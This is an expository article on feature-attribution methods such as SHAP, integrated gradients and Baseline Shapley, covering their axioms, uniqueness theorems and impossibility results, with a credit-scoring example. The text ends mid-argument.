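# Can a feature-attribution method satisfy every reasonable axiom?

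## Feature attributions, baselines and axioms

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution. The features might be the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application, and the output is a number, such as a credit score. When the model is a neural network with millions of parameters, nobody can work out the reasons for an output by inspecting the parameters, so an attribution serves as a short substitute. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, were published in 2017. Defenders of each method often cite a theorem that, they say, shows it is the only one with a certain list of desirable properties, called axioms. Other researchers dispute how much these theorems prove, and whether users learn what they wanted to know from a method with the right properties.

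Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants on n features. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be one applicant's values and f(x) the model's score. An attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ) with one number per feature. If income is the first feature and φ₁ = 2, the method attributes two points of this applicant's score to income. A negative number means that the feature lowered the score. Each applicant gets a separate vector, so this kind of attribution does not rank features by how much they matter across all the bank's customers.

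### Absent features and what replaces them

"Contributed two points" makes sense only relative to some comparison. The bank cannot delete the applicant's income and compute a score without it, because most models need a value for every input, so another value has to replace the income.

The simplest stand-in is a *baseline*, a single reference input x′. The bank might pick a typical applicant. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggest an all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. They defend the idea by analogy with blame, since people who hold a cause responsible for an outcome implicitly compare it with the case where the cause was absent.

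A more general choice is an *input measure* μ, a probability distribution over inputs from which the analysis draws replacement values, such as the distribution of all past applicants. A baseline is the special case where all the probability lies on one point. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use input measures in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which lets them treat SHAP and integrated gradients together.

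Some methods also need to know what the model would return if only some of the features were available. A *coalition* S is a subset of the features, those that count as present. A *value function* v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition, and one reads that number as the output when only the features in S are known. With a single baseline the rule is

v(S) = f(x inside S, x′ outside S).

v({income}) is the score of a hybrid applicant who has the real applicant's income and the reference applicant's values for everything else. If the input measure is spread over many applicants, v(S) is the average score of many hybrids. A *marginal* value function draws the absent features independently of the known ones, while a *conditional* value function draws them given the known ones, so a high earner's missing savings value is drawn from those of other high earners. The two agree when the features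 are statistically independent.

### Why researchers wanted axioms

An engineer can check a credit model's predictions against who repaid, but no data set records how many points of an applicant's score came from income. Attribution methods therefore have no ground truth, and the obvious substitutes for one are unreliable.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss two empirical tests of attribution methods. The first randomly varies the intensities of the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's output falls, since a good attribution should identify the pixels whose loss lowers the output most. But the altered picture may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. In the second, people draw a box around the object in the picture, and the test measures what share of the attribution lands inside. A correct method scores worse on this test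 whenever the model uses the surroundings. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, the pixels of the leaf also received credit, and the leaf may well have helped the network. Every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the side effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. The bank would have the same problem if a method gave a large score to the applicant's postcode, because it could not tell from the attribution alone whether the method was wrong or the model had learned to use postcodes.

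Some researchers turned to axioms because attributions have no ground truth. An *axiom* is a property that an attribution method must have for every model in some class, and one can prove or refute it with pencil and paper. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) also link axioms to the missing ground truth in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that such a property is a theorem about the method, so it still holds if the data set or architecture changes. They also see axioms as a way to locate disagreements between methods, which are common. By their account, an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

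Proving that a method satisfies an axiom does not show that the axiom is desirable. Each axiom needs its own justification, and the justifications given vary considerably in strength.

### The main axioms

Let φᵢ(x, f) be the score that the method assigns to feature i when explaining model f at input x, with the baseline x′ held fixed.

Under *completeness* the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

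φ₁(x, f) + … + φₙ(x, f) = f(x) − f(x′).

When the baseline is an input measure μ, the average output under μ replaces f(x′). Completeness is also called efficiency (in game theory), conservation, summation-to-delta and local accuracy. It matters most when someone acts on the attribution values themselves. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features, where a customer might want the whole surcharge explained. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) regard completeness as arguably part of the question, since the aim is to apportion the difference in output. Completeness alone is a weak requirement, because a method that always gave the entire difference to the first feature would satisfy it.

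The *dummy axiom* applies to features that never affect the output. If f(z) = f(z′) for every pair of inputs z and z′ that differ only in feature i, then φᵢ(x, f) = 0 at every x. Suppose the bank's score stops rising with income above a certain level and the applicant earns far more than that. Small changes in income then make no difference for this applicant, but income is not a dummy feature because it affects the score at lower levels, so the axiom does not determine its attribution.

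Game theorists call the dummy axiom the null player axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it Sensitivity(b). Their Sensitivity(a) is a different axiom, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Completeness guarantees this as long as the unchanged features get a score of zero. The plain derivative of the model violates Sensitivity(a). For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there. The output is 1 higher at an input of 2 than at a baseline of 0, but the derivative at 2 is zero, so a method that reports derivatives gives the only feature a score of zero.

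*Linearity* concerns weighted sums of models. For any models f and g and any numbers a and b,

φᵢ(x, a·f + b·g) = a·φᵢ(x, f) + b·φᵢ(x, g).

If the bank averages the scores of two models, the attribution for the average is the average of the two attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi justify this by arguing that an attribution already forces a linear summary on the model, so it should preserve any linear structure the model has.

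Bilodeau and colleagues use the word "linear" for a weaker property, and readers who miss this will misread their theorems. Their condition applies only to models without interactions, which are sums of one-feature functions:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

In an additive model, this property requires each feature to receive the score it would get if its own function fᵢ were the whole model. It places no constraint on models in which features interact. Any method that satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and full linearity also has this weaker property. When a model depends on feature i alone, the dummy axiom gives every other feature zero, so completeness gives feature i exactly fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves this step. Linearity then extends the result to sums of such single-feature models.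 An impossibility result that assumes only the weaker property therefore applies to more methods than one that assumes full linearity.

*Symmetry* requires that φᵢ(x, f) = φⱼ(x, f) whenever swapping the values of features i and j never changes the output, xᵢ = xⱼ, and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ. Suppose a credit score depends only on the total held in two savings accounts. If an applicant has the same balance in each, the two accounts should receive equal attribution scores. If the balances are 1 and 3, symmetry doesn't require equal attribution scores, because xᵢ ≠ xⱼ.

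*Implementation invariance* requires the attribution to depend only on the function the model computes. If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then φᵢ(x, f) = φᵢ(x, g) for every feature. Two training runs can end with different parameters that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for the explanations to differ in that case. They show that two earlier methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack the property. Both pass the output back through the network layer by layer, using finite differences instead of derivatives. The chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so the result depends on how the network is structured. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom. The axiom suits a user who cares how the bank's model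 treats applicants, but an engineer studying the network's internals might reasonably want attributions that reflect them.

Longer lists exist. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use *consistency*: if a model changes so that adding a feature makes at least as large a difference to every coalition as before, the feature's score must not fall. Ancona and colleagues include *continuity*, under which nearly identical inputs get nearly identical scores. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss several more:

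- *Affine scale invariance*: the units and zero point of a feature make no difference, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.
- *Demand monotonicity*: if the output never decreases as a feature rises, raising that feature's value in the explained input never lowers its score.
- *Proportionality*: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values.

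Game theorists originally stated their axioms about the value function v, while a user of the bank's model cares about f, and this difference complicates nearly all of these axioms. In the original sense, feature i is a dummy when v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S. With a single baseline, a feature that f does not depend on is also a dummy. With a conditional value function it may not be, since learning an applicant's shoe size can shift the expected value of height, and the model may depend on height. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the axioms still hold for v in that case but can no longer be read naturally as statements about the model.

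### The Shapley and integrated-gradients formulas

Lloyd Shapley devised the value that bears his name in the early 1950s, as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. To apply it to a model, one lets the features be the players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain feature i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the amount by which the value rises when i joins the coalition S. The first bracket is a weight, in which |S| is the number of features in S and the exclamation mark is the factorial. The weight has a simple meaning. Line up all n features in random order, and it is the probability that exactly the members of S stand ahead of i. The Shapley value is therefore the average difference a feature makes on arrival, over all orders of arrival.

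SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the Shapley value to a model. Lundberg and Lee define it with a conditional value function, but because conditional averages are hard to compute, they offer approximations that treat the features as independent. Sundararajan and Najmi call the version with a single baseline "Baseline Shapley", and it is the easiest to compute by hand.

Integrated gradients uses derivatives in place of coalitions:

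φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input being explained. At each point on the line, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes. The integral averages that rate along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. This formula also comes from economics, where Robert Aumann and Shapley developed it in the 1970s and cost-sharing theorists used it to split the cost of a joint project.

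Now let the bank's model be f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ for income and x₂ for length of credit history, both on scales where zero marks the reference applicant. The applicant is at (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The four coalitions have the values

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 3, v({1, 2}) = 5.

With two features, both weights equal ½. Adding income first changes the output by 2 − 0 = 2, and adding it second changes the output by 5 − 3 = 2, so its Shapley value is 2. Adding credit history changes the output by 3 in either order, so its Shapley value is 3. For integrated gradients, the derivatives are 2 and 3 everywhere on the line and each feature changes by 1, so the scores are again 2 and 3. They add up to 5, as completeness requires.

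Ancona and colleagues show that four methods give exactly the Shapley values on any linear model with a zero baseline: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, *gradient × input* (each feature's derivative times its value) and *occlusion* (set one feature to zero and record the drop in output). Linear models are the only case where most people would agree on the correct attributions, so comparing these methods against agreed answers can't show which is better.

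### Where the methods start to disagree

Two methods can disagree only if the model has curvature or interactions between features, and which of these is required depends on which two methods are compared. The table lists the scores for income and credit history, in that order, for four small models at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

| Model | Output minus baseline output | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
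|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ | 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| x₁² + 3x₂ | 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| x₁x₂² | 1 | 1, 2 | ⅓, ⅔ | ½, ½ |

Curvature alone can make gradient × input violate completeness, as it does from the second row on, but it does not make integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley disagree. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree on every sum of differentiable one-feature functions, however curved. They must agree because completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity together determine the scores for such models, and both methods satisfy all three. They also agree on plain products of different features, which covers many commonly used regression models.

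Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give different scores for x₁x₂². Baseline Shapley uses only the model's values at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where x₁x₂² equals x₁x₂, so it gives both models the same scores. Integrated gradients uses the derivatives along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two models differ. At the point (α, α), the derivatives of x₁x₂² are α² for income and 2α² for credit history, and their integrals are ⅓ and ⅔. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

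Both methods satisfy all five main axioms when Shapley uses a single baseline. These axioms therefore do not determine a unique method, and each uniqueness theorem needs a further condition.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 data points from a sum of five one-feature functions, fitted neural networks to them and compared the two methods at 100 inputs. The methods give the same scores on the true function, but their scores differed slightly on the fitted networks, which only approximate a sum. Feng and colleagues consider the choice between the methods largely a matter of convenience. Integrated gradients needs derivatives, so it can't be used on decision trees. Exact Shapley values require the model's output on all 2ⁿ coalitions of features, which Ancona and colleagues consider practical only up to 20 to 25 features. Feng and colleagues,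 a team at a bank, ran only one small set of simulations on tabular data, which is weak evidence about image or language models.

### Methods that start somewhere else

In the *axiomatic* approach, researchers first choose the properties a method should have, then derive the method from them. With enough properties, only one method may remain. In a *non-axiomatic* approach, they start with cases simple enough to settle by inspection, an approximation goal or a task, then check which properties the resulting method has.

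Taimeskhanov and Garreau see no consensus on what makes an explanation correct and consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They start with simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose a score for each feature of such a function, then extend the scores to complicated models by adding these functions together. This extension relies on linearity, the only one of the usual axioms they keep.

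LIME, a method from 2016, approximates the model near a given input. It switches parts of the input on and off, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Lundberg and Lee found that one choice of weights, with no penalty for complexity, makes this regression return the Shapley values exactly. The approximation and axiomatic approaches can therefore give the same numbers, but the reasons for trusting them differ. Lundberg and Lee chose their weights to satisfy the axioms, whereas LIME's weights were a matter of judgement.

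Bilodeau and colleagues would start by defining the task. Their examples include a doctor who needs to know whether a model is using a watermark on an X-ray, and a loan applicant who wonders whether a better credit score would change the predicted risk of default. They argue that once the question is this specific, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better than a sophisticated attribution. For the applicant, that means changing only the credit score and checking whether the predicted risk changes.

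## What makes Shapley values and integrated gradients unique

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one attribution method for value functions satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Many attribution methods for models satisfy all four, so integrated gradients is unique only under further axioms. The first published claims that it is unique left out some of these.

### Shapley's theorem

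In game theory, a game is a value function v on the coalitions of n players, with v(∅) = 0. A model's value function meets this condition once we subtract the baseline output from every v(S). Shapley proved that only one rule turns every game into a vector of scores while satisfying completeness, the dummy axiom, symmetry and additivity. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores. Additivity, the part of linearity that the proof needs, means that the scores for v + w are the scores for v plus the scores for w.

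Shapley proved this for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose value by merging. A credit model can easily break that condition, so feature attribution needs the version for all games, which has a short proof. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines the proof using *unanimity games*. The unanimity game for a coalition T assigns 1 to every coalition that includes all of T and 0 to every other coalition.

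Suppose we multiply that game by a number c. Players outside T never change the game's value, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Completeness makes the scores add up to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|.

Every game is a sum of such pieces. Start with single players and work up to larger coalitions, letting c_T be whatever part of v(T) the smaller coalitions inside T don't already account for. Additivity then fixes the score of every player:

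φᵢ = Σ c_T / |T|, summed over every coalition T that contains i.

This leaves no freedom, and the result equals the average over orders of arrival.

Suppose the bank's score is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂, with the applicant at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). Income alone adds 2 to the score, credit history alone adds 3, and both together add 9. The pieces are therefore 2 for income, 3 for credit history and 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 for the pair. Each feature's attribution is its own piece plus half of the shared one, which gives 4 for income and 5 for credit history.

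Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that any two of symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity allow allocations other than the Shapley value. Always adding income first gives 2 and 7 here, and breaks only symmetry. An even split among all features breaks only the dummy axiom. An even split among the features that are not dummies breaks only additivity. It gives income 2 in the model 2x₁ and credit history 3 in the model 3x₂, but gives each 2½ in 2x₁ + 3x₂. The proof relies most on additivity, which extends the result from unanimity games, where few would object to an even split, to every other game.

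Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms fix the value of v even if they hold only for games made by adding and subtracting subgames of v. With a single baseline, a subgame is what remains when some features stay at their baseline values. This partly answers the objection that additivity ties the bank's model to games the bank will never encounter. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness without additivity, from completeness, a zero score for absent features, and restricted forms of symmetry and of Lundberg and Lee's consistency.

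All these theorems assume a fixed value function. The 2025 proof, for instance, assumes a function that determines which input the model receives for each pattern of present and absent features. If the bank switches from a marginal to a conditional value function, the same theorem gives a different set of scores as the unique answer. For this reason, Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of SHAP.

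x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² also have the same value function v at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, so no theorem about v can determine whether they should get different scores. Only axioms that refer to f can distinguish them.

### Repairing the claim for integrated gradients

A *path method* follows any route γ(t) from the baseline to the input, not only the straight line of integrated gradients, and credits each feature with the change in output due to its own movement:

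φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt.

Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, citing a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They conceded that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms, but integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 evaluations.

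Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that the first step fails. Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs. It assumes that the cost function is smooth, starts at zero and never falls as demand rises, that the baseline is zero, and that no share is negative. A neural network's output can have kinks and can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. Friedman's paths are also *monotone*, meaning that each feature moves in only one direction, from its baseline value to its input value.

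Without Friedman's assumptions, a method whose path doubles back also satisfies the axioms. For f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is credit history, one such path goes once round the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Credit history scores 2 because it rises twice while income is at 1, and income scores −1 because it falls once while credit history is at 1. The scores add up to the correct total, and the method is linear and gives dummy features zero, but income gets a negative score even though more income never lowers the model's output.

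Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and this new axiom exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. Both integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley are such averages. Their paper left open whether every method that satisfies the first three axioms is an average over paths that may double back.

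The second step has a gap as well. Symmetry applies only when two features have the same input value and the same baseline value, so Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, construct a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a bent path in others. They call their example artificial and see no reason to use it, but it refutes the uniqueness claim.

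In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find that a stronger symmetry axiom doesn't close the gap, while affine scale invariance does. One can rescale any input and baseline so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. Affine scale invariance then forces the path to keep the same shape for all inputs, and on that one shape symmetry makes all features move together. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method in each of these groups:

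- monotone path methods with symmetry and affine scale invariance;
- methods with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality;
- methods with completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and *symmetric monotonicity*, under which a feature with a steeper effect throughout the box between baseline and input gets at least as high a score per unit of change, even when one compares two different features;
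- methods that divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, and whose scores for a smooth model are the limit of their scores for its Taylor polynomials.

The group of axioms that includes proportionality corrects an earlier claim by Sundararajan and Najmi. Their proof split a model into a difference of two non-decreasing functions and treated the attributions of each function as cost shares, but their axioms did not prevent those shares from being negative.

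Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the first three results to networks with kinks, where symmetric monotonicity must be either reworded or combined with non-decreasing positivity. The extended results cover only inputs where integrated gradients exists. It does not exist for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, because the straight line from the baseline to the input runs along the kink, where the derivatives are undefined.

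### Two answers for x₁x₂²

For the function x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Baseline Shapley gives ½ to each feature, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ to x₁ (income) and ⅔ to x₂ (credit history). Both methods satisfy the five main axioms and affine scale invariance, so some other property must distinguish them.

A lottery shows how the two methods differ. It draws three thresholds at random between 0 and 1, one for income and two for credit history, and pays 1 if the applicant meets all three. The applicant meets the income threshold with probability x₁ and both credit history thresholds with probability x₂², so the average payment is x₁x₂². Integrated gradients raises both features together, and the payment comes when they pass the last threshold. Each threshold is equally likely to be last, so income gets ⅓ of the credit and credit history gets ⅔. Baseline Shapley raises one feature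 all the way before it moves the other, and averages over the two orders. The payment always comes while the second feature is rising, however many thresholds that feature has, so each feature gets ½.

Proportionality leads to the same thirds by algebra. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with a zero baseline, the scores must be in the ratio x₁ : x₂. Completeness then gives income

x₁(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁³ + 2x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂².

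The model expands to x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³. By linearity, income's score is the sum of its scores on these four terms, and by affine scale invariance, its share of each term is the same at every input. Income's share of the term 3x₁x₂² must therefore be ⅓, since its score from that term has to be x₁x₂².

Demand monotonicity favors Baseline Shapley over integrated gradients. It requires that a feature's score not fall as its value rises if the output never falls as that value rises. Under integrated gradients, a feature with a higher input value passes its thresholds earlier on the path, so it is less likely to be the feature that passes the last threshold, and its score can fall. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, the second feature scores ½ at x₂ = ½ but 0 at x₂ = 3, although the output never falls as x₂ rises. Among methods that average over monotone paths that keep their shape under rescaling,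 only those that move one feature at a time satisfy demand monotonicity. Of these, only Baseline Shapley also satisfies symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer attributions that reflect the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it evenly, which they call naive. But exponents depend on how the bank records its data. If it stores z = x₂² instead of x₂, the score x₁x₂² becomes x₁z, and integrated gradients gives ½ to each feature instead of ⅔ to x₂. Affine scale invariance keeps the attributions the same when the bank switches from years to months, but not when it switches to squares. Baseline Shapley gives ½ either way because it evaluates the score only at the corners. The ⅔ is therefore the better answer only if the scale on which the bank measures credit history is meaningful.

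### Which cost-sharing axioms conflict

Economists had already faced this choice in cost sharing, where xᵢ is the amount that agent i demands, f(x) is the cost of meeting all demands, and the attribution to i is what agent i pays. The integrated-gradients formula comes from Aumann-Shapley pricing. This method treats every small unit of demand as a separate player, computes the units' Shapley values, and charges each agent the total for the units they demanded. Baseline Shapley instead treats each agent's whole demand as one player.

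In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1995) studied methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy the dummy axiom. They considered four further axioms: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, proportionality (which they call average cost pricing for homogeneous goods), and an upper bound on each share when the goods are homogeneous. They found that exactly three pairs of these four axioms are compatible, and that each of those pairs determines a method or a family of methods.

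The table applies these methods to the score min(x₁ + x₂, 3), which rises with the total balance of two savings accounts until that total reaches 3. The balances are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero.

| Compatible pair | Method | Path | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance, demand monotonicity | Random-order values; with symmetry, Baseline Shapley | One feature at a time | ½, 2½ |
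| Scale invariance, proportionality | Aumann-Shapley pricing (integrated gradients) | Straight line | ¾, 2¼ |
| Demand monotonicity, upper bound | Serial cost sharing | All features rise by equal amounts until each reaches its own value | 1, 2 |

No other combination is possible, because demand monotonicity contradicts proportionality, and the upper bound contradicts both proportionality and scale invariance. Any three of the four axioms include at least one of these contradictory pairs. A method therefore can't satisfy both demand monotonicity, which favours Baseline Shapley, and proportionality, which favours integrated gradients, even if it gives up scale invariance.

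Friedman and Moulin proved this for cost sharing, where shares are never negative. The result also holds for any attribution method that satisfies non-decreasing positivity, because such a method is a cost-sharing method when restricted to non-decreasing models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say only that attribution methods in general may face the same limit.

The bank has to choose, and its setting can guide the choice. Feng and colleagues consider proportionality desirable in computer vision, where all features are pixel intensities and can sensibly be added. Income and credit history have no common unit, so proportionality is of little use there. A lender would have more trouble explaining a violation of monotonicity, such as a longer credit history receiving a smaller attribution. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, counts monotonicity among the most important kinds of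 domain knowledge in finance. It also reports that Baseline Shapley preserves symmetric monotonicity only when one compares a feature with itself. The savings accounts show how it fails between two features. A dollar has the same effect in either account, yet Baseline Shapley attributes ½ per unit to the first and about 0.83 per unit to the second.

### How close every method must be to gradient × input

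Taimeskhanov and Garreau work out what completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity imply without any of these further axioms. Their argument starts from single-feature models, where the first two axioms already fix the scores. Linearity extends this to linear models. Any smooth model is a linear model plus a remainder R, by Taylor expansion around a point x₀, and so

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

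where ∇f(x₀) is the vector of derivatives at x₀ and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With x₀ = x and a zero baseline, the first term is gradient × input.

The remainder's attribution could still be large. To bound it, they restrict inputs to the unit cube and assume that the method is *Lipschitz continuous* in the model: if two models never differ by more than ε on the cube, their attributions at x differ by at most L·ε in Euclidean length, for some constant L that may depend on x. Let M be the largest curvature of f on the cube, measured by the operator norm of its matrix of second derivatives. The remainder is at most M/2 times the squared distance from x₀, and squared distances in the cube are at most n. Therefore

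‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ L·n·M / 2.

If M is zero, the model is linear and the remainder is also zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that any method that satisfies these axioms behaves like gradient × input and may share its known faults, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector on images.

The continuity assumption excludes integrated gradients. The function 0.01·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its derivatives are 100 and −100 everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives scores of 100 and −100. Raising the frequency makes the scores arbitrarily large, so no constant L can bound them. Integrated gradients does stay near gradient × input when curvature is small, but this is because the derivatives can't change much along the path, not because of the continuity assumption. A direct calculation bounds the gap by M√n/2.

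Baseline Shapley satisfies the assumption, but the bound can be too loose to be informative. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), L is 2 and M is about 3.24, so the bound is about 6.5. The actual distance between the Baseline Shapley scores (½, ½) and the gradient × input scores (1, 2) is about 1.6, and the total output being attributed is only 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their theorem to networks with kinks by smoothing the kinks, but as the smoothing becomes finer, the curvature at a kink grows without limit, and so does the bound.

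Their formula also holds for every x₀ in the cube, so by this bound the scores are just as close to the gradient at the baseline times the input. The theorem establishes that all these methods agree on nearly linear models, where gradients hardly vary from point to point, but it gives no special role to the gradient at the explained input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau call completeness and the dummy axiom "overly restrictive", and their result on single-feature models supports this better than the bound does. Suppose a score depends only on income, rises from 0 to 10 and then levels off. For an applicant on the flat part, the two axioms require an attribution of 10 to income, although a raise would not change the score. Someone interested in local behaviour has good reason to find that too rigid. But even with linearity added, the axioms allow many ways to divide an interaction. Monotone paths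 alone can produce every split of the credit for x₁x₂², from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a path that doubles back can produce splits outside that range. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom, so they still have to choose how to divide an interaction.

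## Demands that no attribution method can meet together

Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy the five main axioms, so those axioms are consistent. Contradictions appear when users ask for more. Some cost-sharing axioms conflict with each other, but the four conflicts below are closer to what a reader of an attribution might expect without thinking about it. In each conflict, a user wants the scores to stay the same, or nearly the same, when something the scores depend on changes.

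### One set of scores for every baseline

Taimeskhanov and Garreau point out that papers often state completeness for every baseline x′ at once. If the scores don't depend on the baseline, only a constant model can meet this demand. Suppose that for every x′

φ₁(x, f) + … + φₙ(x, f) = f(x) − f(x′).

The left-hand side does not contain x′, so the right-hand side must have the same value for every x′. This is possible only if f is constant. With the bank's model 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the applicant at (1, 1), the same scores would have to add up to 5 for the baseline (0, 0) and to 3 for the baseline (1, 0).

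One remedy is to compute a separate set of scores for each baseline, as integrated gradients does. The bank must then report its reference applicant with the scores. Averaging the scores over many baselines gives a single set again, but those scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the baselines, which is the wrong total for most individual baselines.

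Removing the baseline doesn't work either. Suppose the scores must add up to f(x) itself, and the model always returns 7. No feature affects the output, so the dummy axiom gives every feature a score of zero, and the total is 0 instead of 7. One could add a separate score for the constant, like the intercept in a regression, but then part of the output isn't attributed to any feature.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove two more contradictions of this kind. One involves a local dummy axiom, under which a feature gets zero if it makes no difference within some distance of the explained input. If an applicant is far along the flat part of the score that rises with income from 0 to 10 and then levels off, the local axiom gives every feature zero, while completeness requires the attributions to add up to 10. Attributions that reflect local behaviour in this sense therefore cannot also satisfy completeness.

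The other conflict arises if interchangeable features must receive equal scores at every input, even where their values differ. If a model's output is the total of two savings accounts with balances of 1 and 3, each account scores 2 under this demand, but completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom require scores of 1 and 3. This stronger form of symmetry is easy to abandon because the accounts hold different amounts.

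Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom together with two additions to the usual axioms, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore seem too pessimistic when they suspect that almost any change to the usual axioms makes them incoherent.

### Completeness and weak dependence on the input

In many neural networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a *bias*, and replaces negative results with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its possible inputs fall into regions, and within each region it computes w·x + b for some weights w and constant b. One more unit of income has the same effect everywhere in a region, so it seems reasonable to want the scores to be the same everywhere in it. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret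 (2019) call this requirement *weak dependence*, meaning that within a region the scores depend only on w and b. The plain derivative has this property.

If completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the scores can't also be constant throughout the region unless all the weights are zero. Their sum would stay the same while the output changed with x. This proves less than it seems to, because the weights can describe a linear model without adding up to its output. They only need to be multiplied by the feature values before they are added.

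Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask for something much weaker than a sum. They call scores complete if some fixed rule can recover f(x) from the scores and x. Even this is too much to ask alongside weak dependence:

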